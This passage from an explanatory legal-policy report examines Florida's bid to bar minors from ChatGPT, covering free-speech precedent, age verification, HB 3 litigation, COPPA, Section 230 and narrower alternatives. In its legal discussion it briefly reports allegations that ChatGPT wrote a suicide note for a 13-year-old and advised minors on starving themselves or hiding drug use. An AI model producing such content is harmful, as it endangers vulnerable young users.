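The state's best answer is that a chatbot is different from a game. A game has much the same script for every player, whereas ChatGPT wrote a suicide note for a user registered as a 13-year-old. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one. If Florida can show that current models still encourage particular children to harm themselves, its evidence will be better than California's was. That evidence would justify stopping those answers, but not barring a 17-year-old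 from asking about the French Revolution.

### Whether adults may have to prove their age

To keep minors out, OpenAI would have to check the ages of adults too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

The Court upheld the law six to three under intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and not restrict substantially more speech than that aim requires. The three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted what adults could read based on content.

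The majority reasoned that minors have no right to material that is obscene for their age, so a state may keep it from them. This power includes the power to require proof of age. Although adults have a right to the material, they have no right to avoid the age check, so the majority saw the burden on adults as incidental.

That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to ChatGPT. Most of the answers teenagers seek from it, such as how to solve an equation or write a cover letter, are lawful for them to read. If the state has no power to keep those answers from minors, it can't use that power to justify making adults show identification. Many users also tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't want connected to their name, so an ID check may deter adults from asking questions.

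*Paxton* would support an age check for sexual material on ChatGPT, including the erotic mode OpenAI has postponed. Florida's lawyers can also cite it more broadly, since it confirms that states may require online age checks and that these don't always trigger strict scrutiny. But in August 2025, when the Supreme Court temporarily let Mississippi enforce age checks for social media, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

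### Florida's law on social media accounts

Florida has already defended limits on minors' internet use in court. Its 2024 law, House Bill 3 (HB 3), covers social media platforms that children use heavily and that have features such as infinite scroll or autoplay videos. ChatGPT probably falls outside the law, which covers services where people post material or view others' posts. The table compares HB 3 and two similar laws with the request about ChatGPT.

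| Rule | What it restricts | Latest known ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's HB 3 | Under-14s can't have accounts on covered platforms, and 14- and 15-year-olds need a parent's consent | A federal appeals court allowed enforcement on 14 October 2026 |
| Georgia's SB 351 | Under-16s need a parent's consent for social media accounts | The same court rejected a challenge on 15 October 2026 |
| Texas's app-store law | App stores must check users' ages, and minors need a parent's consent to download apps | A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, and Texas appealed |
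| Florida's request about ChatGPT | Nobody under 18 may use it | None |

Two technology industry groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued over HB 3 in 2024. Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025 as probably unconstitutional. The Ocala Gazette's *State seeks OK to enforce social media law* reported Florida's argument that the law regulates commercial activity. In its appeal brief, the State of Florida (2025) argued that HB 3 targets "addictive design features, not children's speech", and that companies can't assert children's rights.

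The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, voted 2–1 to suspend Walker's order on 25 November 2025. The majority thought HB 3 would probably pass intermediate scrutiny, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Lifts Injunction* (2025). The judges disagreed about whether the law was content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what people say, according to Calvert's *Restricting Minors’ Access to Social Media* (2026). Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in dissent that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported the industry groups, argued for strict scrutiny because the law singles out forums for speech and debate.

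On 14 October 2026 a unanimous panel of the same court set Walker's order aside. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3" (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). The court said the law implicates the First Amendment but "likely does so in a content-neutral manner" (White, *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law*, Associated Press, 2026). Florida can now enforce HB 3, but the ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so a court could still strike the law down later in the case. NetChoice said it was considering its options.

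The October ruling is the best free speech precedent Florida has. The state can argue that here too, its order would apply whatever minors want to discuss, and that it objects to features that keep young people online. A Florida state judge isn't bound by the Eleventh Circuit but would probably take its reasoning seriously.

The differences between HB 3 and Florida's demand still favour OpenAI. The November majority stressed that HB 3 only stops children from creating accounts on certain platforms and doesn't block them "from accessing social media altogether". Florida wants to end all use of ChatGPT by minors, which would include use without an account. HB 3 also doesn't restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, and it lets parents decide whether 14- and 15-year-olds can have accounts.

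Under HB 3, a platform can regain young users by changing its design. Florida told the court that the law leaves platforms free to reach children "through non-addictive means", according to CBS News. But under the order as the press describes it, OpenAI would have to exclude teenagers even if it removed ChatGPT's memory or added breaks to conversations.

Florida's lawsuit against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, is an even closer parallel because Uthmeier also asked for a temporary injunction in that case. Walker refused in August 2025 because he found HB 3 probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). The Eleventh Circuit set that refusal aside on 14 October 2026 and sent the case to state court, where a judge may now have to decide whether to order Snap to comply. Uthmeier has no statute specifying which ages ChatGPT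 must exclude, as he does for Snapchat.

The industry groups challenged HB 3 as a whole, but a company can instead argue that a law is unconstitutional as applied to its own service. TikTok argues this in a case Uthmeier filed in June 2026, saying HB 3 shrinks its audience of "willing listeners" (Waagmeester, 2026, *TikTok wants state's suit dismissed*). In the Georgia case, NetChoice lost mainly because it hadn't shown how the law would affect the full range of services the law covers (quoted in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). OpenAI would be in a position similar to TikTok's and would have to discuss only one order and one product.

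The Texas ruling is more helpful to OpenAI than the Georgia one. In a case brought by a group representing Texas students, federal judge Robert Pitman found that the app-store law probably violates the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Judge Issues Injunction To Stop Enforcement Of Texas App Age Verification Law* (2025). He compared the law to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door. ChatGPT resembles a bookshop because it offers answers on almost any subject. But Texas has appealed, so OpenAI's lawyers would have to check whether Pitman's order is still in force before relying on it.

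### Whether the order regulates speech or a product

Florida will probably try to avoid most of this by arguing that it is regulating how OpenAI designs and sells a product. Conway's order in *Garcia* gives that argument some support. She allowed product liability claims based on defects in the Character.AI app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages and its use of characters with human mannerisms, but not claims based on the ideas the app expressed.

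Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that a developer's design choices are part of its expression and that nobody can describe the defects without describing the app's content. He also cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted users. The judge thought that "addictive" was largely another word for engaging, and that speech doesn't lose protection because it is effective.

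Goldman's criticism goes too far for some features, since a court could require a registration page to check a date of birth without considering anything ChatGPT writes. But the harms Florida relies on to exclude minors come mostly from what ChatGPT tells them, such as how to starve themselves or hide drug use, so a court may find it hard to call that order content-neutral. The motion's other requests don't help Florida on this point, since an order to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language would directly regulate how it speaks.

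Florida can also make the argument under public nuisance law. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop as a nuisance because prostitution took place there. The illegal conduct had nothing to do with the books, so the First Amendment didn't protect the shop from closure. Florida would have to show that ChatGPT's danger is also separate from its words, which seems possible for data collection but not for bad advice.

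Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that forbid speech before it happens. OpenAI would cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance. The state can distinguish the case because ChatGPT would remain available to adults and the order wouldn't forbid any particular message.

Even if the order is content-neutral, it may have to meet a stricter test than HB 3 did. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about a Florida judge's limits on protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court said that an injunction carries more risk of censorship than a general law. A content-neutral injunction must therefore burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. If safer settings for teenagers would be enough to serve that interest, OpenAI could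 argue that the order fails this test.

Florida does have a good argument about data from children under 13. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that could have shut down TikTok in the US, because Congress's reason for it, keeping Americans' data from China, was unrelated to speech. Protecting young children's data is also unrelated to speech. That goal supports the parental consent request, but it doesn't explain why 17-year-olds should be excluded.

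### Whether COPPA overrides Florida's request about data

COPPA, the federal law on data from children under 13, bars states from imposing liability for activities it covers if their treatment of those activities is "inconsistent" with COPPA's own. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption.

Courts have read that clause narrowly. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), parents used state law to sue over data that Google allegedly collected from children watching YouTube. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that COPPA doesn't preempt state claims against conduct that COPPA forbids. The FTC, which enforces COPPA, agreed. This reading supports Florida's consent request, which largely repeats COPPA's duties.

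OpenAI has a better argument where Florida asks for more than COPPA requires. Florida's June request left out COPPA's knowledge requirement for general services, and OpenAI can say that Congress deliberately spared companies that don't know a user is a child. The state's best answer is that the rules are consistent because OpenAI can obey both. If the judge doubts this, adding COPPA's knowledge requirement to the order would remove any conflict.

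COPPA is unlikely to preempt the request to exclude minors, because it doesn't cover teenagers aged 13 to 17 and gives companies no right to serve younger children.

The federal ruling that returned the case to state court left these questions open. The judge found that "complete preemption does not apply", according to Mealey's. Complete preemption turns a state claim into a federal one, so it affects which court hears the claim. OpenAI can still argue before the state judge that COPPA defeats part of Florida's claim.

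### Whether Section 230 protects OpenAI

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected websites from many lawsuits since 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about someone on Facebook, that person generally can't sue Facebook for publishing it.

ChatGPT's answers don't fit this rule well, because ChatGPT writes them. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. OpenAI can say that users supply the prompts and that the model learned from other people's writing, but a user who asks for a diet plan doesn't write the plan. Section 230 might still protect OpenAI when ChatGPT copies a passage from a website. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for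 AI.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers a failure to keep minors out. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed a claim that the dating app Grindr had failed to keep a 15-year-old away from adult users. In 2024, a magistrate judge in Florida had recommended letting a similar claim proceed, partly because Grindr had chosen not to use age detection tools, but the parties ended the case before a final decision. OpenAI's argument is weaker than Grindr's because the danger on Grindr came from messages between users, while a teenager talking to ChatGPT is usually talking to nobody else.

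The Eleventh Circuit's Georgia ruling also helps Florida. NetChoice argued that Section 230 overrode a limit on targeting advertisements at minors. The court said the limit regulates what the platforms themselves do and doesn't treat them as publishers of other people's information. Florida can argue the same about a rule on whom OpenAI serves.

### Whether federal AI policy limits the state

In 2025, Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years. Goldman thought such a moratorium might limit lawsuits like *Garcia*, depending on its final wording. The House of Representatives passed a version in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the budget bill.

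On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against what he considered burdensome state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but Trump also requested a proposal for a federal law that would override state rules while leaving child safety protections in place.

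In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law that would override many state rules on AI but let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers. FDUTPA is a general consumer law, so Florida's suit would have a good chance of surviving even if Congress adopted the recommendations. Congress doesn't appear to have adopted them as of 5 December 2026.

A federal law would be more likely to block Florida's request to halt new models than its demand to exclude minors, because halting new models would affect how OpenAI develops AI for the whole country. A rule about which Floridians may use ChatGPT is closer to the consumer and child protection that states have traditionally handled.

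## A full ban compared with narrower rules

Excluding minors is the broadest of several ways to protect them from ChatGPT. Lawmakers, chatbot companies and other states have mostly preferred narrower measures, such as parental consent, a restricted version for teenagers, limits on features that imitate friendship or romance, or a duty to respond when a user is in danger. Nine more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but only Texas appears to have asked a court to exclude minors.

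| Rule | Harm it mainly addresses | What minors keep or lose | Age checks it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | All the alleged harms, for minors OpenAI identifies | Lose ChatGPT entirely | Everyone |
| Parental consent | Data collection and use that parents don't know about | Keep everything if a parent agrees | Everyone, plus a check on the parent |
| Restricted version | Dangerous advice and sexual content | Keep schoolwork and most questions | Everyone, but mistakes cost adults less |
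| Limits on companion features | Dependence and loneliness | Keep schoolwork, lose the artificial friend | Everyone, or nobody if the limits cover all ages |
| Crisis duties | Suicide and self-harm | Keep everything, lose some privacy | None, except to alert parents |

### Parental consent

A consent rule would let a 15-year-old use all of ChatGPT if a parent agreed. OpenAI would have to find out which users are minors and then check that the person giving consent is an adult, preferably the parent. Companies covered by COPPA already check parental consent for children under 13, using a card payment, a signed form or a video call.

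Florida's legislature considered a rule like this in 2026. Senate Bill 482 would have required a parent's consent before a minor could hold an account on a companion chatbot platform. Parents who agreed could have seen the child's conversations, set time limits and received warnings about self-harm. The Senate passed the bill but the House didn't, and it doesn't appear to have become law as of 5 December 2026. Uthmeier is asking a judge for a stricter rule than the bill would have set.

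The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, would require parental consent for minors to use companion chatbots. It would also make companies tell parents about conversations involving suicidal thoughts. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

Parental consent works poorly when the danger develops after the parent has agreed. According to his parents' lawsuit, Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, about seven months before he died. Many parents would have agreed to that use. A consent rule would have to give them some later sign that their child had started confiding in the chatbot, as the Florida bill tried to do.

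Letting parents read everything has its own drawback, because a teenager whose father is violent, or who is afraid to tell her parents she is pregnant, may need to ask a question without her parents seeing it. Such teenagers would also be the least likely to get parental consent.

### A restricted version for teenagers

OpenAI prefers the teenage version of ChatGPT it already offers over a full ban. "We believe kids should be treated like kids," the company said in a June statement that Fortune (2026) published, pointing to its age prediction and parental tools. The teenage version helps with schoolwork and ordinary questions but excludes graphic content and romantic role play.

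A restricted version needs age checks too, but an adult who fails one loses much less than under a ban. In the worked example, the stricter setting missed fewer minors but wrongly flagged 405,000 adults. Under a ban, those adults would have to show a document or go without ChatGPT. With a restricted version, they could still use it to write code or plan meals, and would need a document only if they wanted the full version. OpenAI could therefore use the stricter setting with far less disruption to adults.

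The weakness of narrower rules is that the restrictions have to work. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers. In 2025 the group had called it a moderate risk. Bot Mutiny first covered the new rating on 8 October, about seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. If the rating rests on tests of the current teenage version, those tests could be the recent evidence that Florida's case lacks.

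A court could order regular independent tests of the teenage version, with penalties if that version failed. This would be harder than testing a ban, because the testers would have to judge thousands of answers and agree on which were harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's broad definition of harm shows how much the result can depend on that judgement.

### Limits on companion features

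Character.AI has imposed the best-known restriction on minors of any chatbot company. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It had already tried milder measures, including a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and activity summaries for parents in March 2025.

Character.AI cut minors' chat time in stages. It identified minors by combining its own age-estimation model with outside services, including Persona, which OpenAI also uses. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos and stories with the characters. On the day open chat ended for minors, Character.AI launched Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a setting and makes choices as the plot develops.

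Little is known about the results of Character.AI's ban. The company said beforehand that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, based partly on the ages users gave. It doesn't appear to have published how many minors it removed, how many passed as adults or how many moved to other chatbots. TechCrunch quoted one Reddit user who was angry about the ban but hoped it would end an addiction. That is encouraging, but it isn't enough to establish whether teenagers were better off six months later.

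The change also didn't end Character.AI's legal trouble. Kentucky sued in January 2026, alleging among other things that the company had misled parents and minors about the service's safety. The state is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Pennsylvania sued in May, alleging that the company's chatbots had posed as doctors, CNN (2026) reports. A company that excludes minors can still owe money for what happened earlier, and its product can still endanger adults.

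Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors within a month but left them its other functions. Florida could cite this as proof that a large chatbot company can exclude minors that quickly, but nearly everything people do on ChatGPT is open-ended chat, so the same rule there would amount to a full ban.

Meta's approach would fit ChatGPT better. In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until it had built a new version, but could keep using its general assistant. OpenAI could similarly stop ChatGPT from acting as a friend or partner to minors while still letting it explain school subjects such as photosynthesis. ChatGPT's version for teenagers already has similar rules.

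Deciding where help ends and companionship begins is difficult. A student may start with an essay about grief and end up talking about her own. She could feel rejected if ChatGPT stops as soon as she mentions her feelings, but if these conversations continue every night for a month, it may become the kind of companion the rule was meant to prevent. A limit on how long or how often minors can have such conversations would probably be easier to apply than a ban on emotional topics.

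Limits on companion features would do little to prevent drug advice or dangerous diet tips, which a chatbot can give in an impersonal tone. Their practical advantage is that a court could apply them to users of all ages, so nobody would have to prove their age. Florida's requests about human-like language and prolonged conversations would work this way, though adults who enjoy a friendly chatbot would lose it too.

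In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, sexual conversations or certain other harms. Newsom supported the bill's aim but worried that its broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. He argued that young people can't prepare for a future full of AI if they aren't allowed to use it.

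The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress that same month, goes further than AB 1064 in one respect. It would ban AI companions for minors outright and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, which would end logged-out use. Minors could still use other chatbots. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion would depend on how courts read the definition, so the bill could produce a narrow rule or something close to Florida's order. The GUARD Act doesn't appear to have become law as of 5 December 2026.

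Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said in October that members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills on AI and that the vast majority hadn't received a committee vote (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). He called it "foolish" to wait for a national solution.

### Duties to respond to a crisis

Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, a narrower law on companion chatbots, on the day he vetoed AB 1064. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. That description plausibly fits ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant.

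SB 243 requires companies to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors;
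- report on their crisis referrals every year, starting in July 2027.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Minors lose almost nothing under this law. The crisis procedure applies to everyone, so it doesn't depend on a correct age estimate. A rule like this could also help adults in crisis, such as Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking.

But a referral may not be enough, as Adam Raine's case suggests. A stronger duty could require the chatbot to stop discussing suicide methods, pass the conversation to trained staff and, in an emergency, contact a parent or the police.

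The number of people in crisis makes this difficult. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, if all 3,000,000 Florida users in the worked example were active weekly, about 4,500 would show such signs each week. Staff could plausibly review that many conversations, but sending the police to 4,500 homes a week would frighten many people and might put some in danger. Teenagers might also stop writing frankly if they knew that a message could bring the police to their home.

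Crisis duties also apply only once there are signs of a crisis, so they don't help a child who spends four hours a day with a chatbot but never mentions suicide. They don't affect data collection or learning either.

### What the other states want

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They coordinated the suits and use the same lawyers, and the complaints contain large identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't.

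In news reports, none of the eight states asks a court to exclude minors. The states want to force OpenAI to change how its products work for young users, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued by Eight States Over Child Safety* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. That request makes most sense if young users stay on ChatGPT. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data among the states' demands.

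The suits rely on different laws. Nebraska's is based partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act (Carolino, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, 2026). Arkansas uses a state law on the privacy of children and teenagers, and alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. It is asking for $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and refunds for users (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Neither these laws nor the payments Arkansas is seeking require OpenAI to exclude teenagers.

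The table compares what the states have requested for young users.

| Case | Exclusion of minors? | Other requests for young users |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's complaint, June | Not specifically | Parental consent for data from under-13s |
| Florida's motion, September | Yes, until the case is decided | The same consent rule |
| Eight states, 14 October | None reported | Changes to ChatGPT |
| Texas, 23 October | Yes, temporarily and permanently | Compliance with the state's law on children online |

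Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and Altman in Collin County. According to Bot Mutiny, his petition asks the court to bar them from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) describes the request as an order to block minors' access. As in Florida, the two wordings could impose different duties.

Paxton's petition avoids one of Uthmeier's problems. Texas asked for both a temporary and a permanent exclusion of minors when it opened the case, so OpenAI can't object that the temporary order goes beyond the final one.

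The Texas suit has a different weakness. It relies on the state's general consumer law and the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act. Paxton alleges that OpenAI doesn't verify the identity of a minor's parent or give verified parents the tools the act requires, such as limits on sharing the child's data. Parents would have no use for those tools if their children couldn't use ChatGPT. A judge who found that OpenAI had broken the act could order it to provide the tools and still let minors use the service.

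Paxton's office asked for something closer to that when it sued Discord. It sought age verification under the SCOPE Act and the safest settings by default for new accounts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*. The office's petition against OpenAI repeats Florida's overstated claim that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check at all.

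Uthmeier predicted in June that other states would join his effort, and nine have now brought their own cases. But only Texas seems to have followed him in seeking to exclude minors.

Iowa already has a narrower rule. The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* covers publicly available AI whose main purpose is to simulate human conversation. That definition may fit ChatGPT more easily than California's, which depends on social needs and relationships. The act's title refers to limitations, required disclosures and civil penalties.

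### The Meta settlement

States can also get changes through settlements. In August 2026 Meta settled claims that it had designed its products to be addictive to children, and could pay up to $18 billion. The cases dated from 2023 and involved 42 attorneys general, according to Platformer's report *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The report doesn't suggest that Meta agreed to exclude teenagers from Instagram or Facebook.

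New Mexico's separate case against Meta shows what a company risks if it doesn't settle. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and in August a judge added $567 million in further relief. Platformer calls that case the template for the eight suits against OpenAI.

A settlement could suit both Florida and OpenAI. OpenAI could agree to measures that a judge might hesitate to impose, such as requiring a linked parent account for every user under 16, and the state would avoid a ruling on free speech. OpenAI could even agree to exclude minors, as NGL Labs did, but it has much more to lose than NGL did. It advertises ChatGPT to families, and teenagers who use it now may pay for it as adults.

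Negotiation can also be slow. The Meta cases took almost three years to settle, long enough for a 15-year-old to become an adult. Negotiated terms can't replace a temporary order if children are in immediate danger, though the two sides could agree on interim measures within weeks.

Part of the Meta deal apparently depends on Meta's rivals, judging by the title of a Tech Policy Press article that Bernard and Hendrix link to. A similar clause could help with OpenAI's complaint that new rules would apply only to it. OpenAI might accept stricter limits sooner if some of them took effect only after its main competitors agreed to the same limits.

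### The case for a full ban

Uthmeier and Paxton are the main officials asking courts to exclude minors from ChatGPT. They argue that OpenAI has had years to make ChatGPT safe for children and hasn't done so. Paxton's office says minors have become addicted to a tool that collects their data "with no parental oversight".

Character.AI's experience offers some support for the view that partial safeguards fail. The company gave parents more information and built a special model for teenagers, but within a year it decided to end open chat for them. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, as well as its own concerns about teenagers. The decision therefore shows that the company found the milder measures inadequate, but not whether they failed to protect children or to satisfy critics.

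The argument about parents is more persuasive. Parents can see that a child is playing a violent game, but from across the room a ChatGPT conversation about suicide looks much like one about algebra, and OpenAI's parental controls don't let parents read either. A ban would give parents a simple rule to enforce, since any use of ChatGPT would be a warning sign. It would help less with a teenager who secretly uses ChatGPT on a friend's phone.

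A ban is also easier to audit than rules about ChatGPT's answers. An auditor would only have to check whether minors can get access, not whether each answer was appropriate. And if nobody knows how safe ChatGPT is for a 14-year-old, there is a reasonable case for making OpenAI prove that the product is safe before minors can use it, as drug companies must before selling a medicine.

A state official can share Uthmeier's anger at OpenAI and still want a safer product instead of a ban. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her state's suit against OpenAI, she quoted Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits, and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept it. But Iowa isn't reported to have asked OpenAI to exclude minors. At the same event, JB McCuskey of West Virginia said that AI would do "remarkable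 things" and must also be safe for children.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, seems to be in a similar position. Its *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) praised the June complaint and urged other states to use existing laws against AI companies. Florida hadn't yet asked for minors to be excluded, so EPIC's praise isn't support for that request.

### The case against a full ban

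OpenAI and Newsom argue that teenagers should keep access to chatbots, with protections. A ban would most obviously take away help with schoolwork. In a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, more than half of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for schoolwork, while about one in eight said they had used them for emotional support or advice. A full ban would therefore remove a very common source of schoolwork help to prevent harms that arise mostly from the much less common use of chatbots for emotional support or advice.

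The loss would be greatest for teenagers with few alternatives. A family that can pay for a tutor would barely notice the ban, but a student whose parents work nights might have nobody else to ask for help with fractions. A dyslexic student may use ChatGPT to simplify a dense chapter or have it read aloud. A student who has just arrived from Haiti can ask for explanations in Haitian Creole. A judge could make exceptions for disability or schoolwork, but OpenAI would then have to verify those too.

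Health questions are harder to weigh. Teenagers may ask a chatbot about puberty, contraception or panic attacks because they are too embarrassed to ask an adult. Good answers can help them and may persuade them to see a doctor, but a teenager may not recognize a bad answer, which can be dangerous, as the tests of GPT-4o showed. The strength of this argument against a ban therefore depends on how good the model's current answers are.

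Florida can reply that teenagers managed without ChatGPT before late 2022 and could go back to books, search engines and teachers. Some would, but others would turn to rival chatbots. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. It has an interest in saying so, but may be at least partly right.

In Texas, Klibanoff reports, Paxton has taken no action against Elon Musk, a major backer of his Senate campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, has drawn criticism for letting users make fake pornographic images from photographs, including photographs of children. Whatever Paxton's motives, a 16-year-old who lost ChatGPT under his order could still use Grok.

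A law that covered every chatbot company would prevent much of that shift. It could also set different rules by age, such as requiring a parent's consent for a 12-year-old but allowing a 17-year-old more freedom. Legislators could revive the consent bill in Florida's next regular session, which begins in March 2027, possibly before the lawsuit reaches trial.
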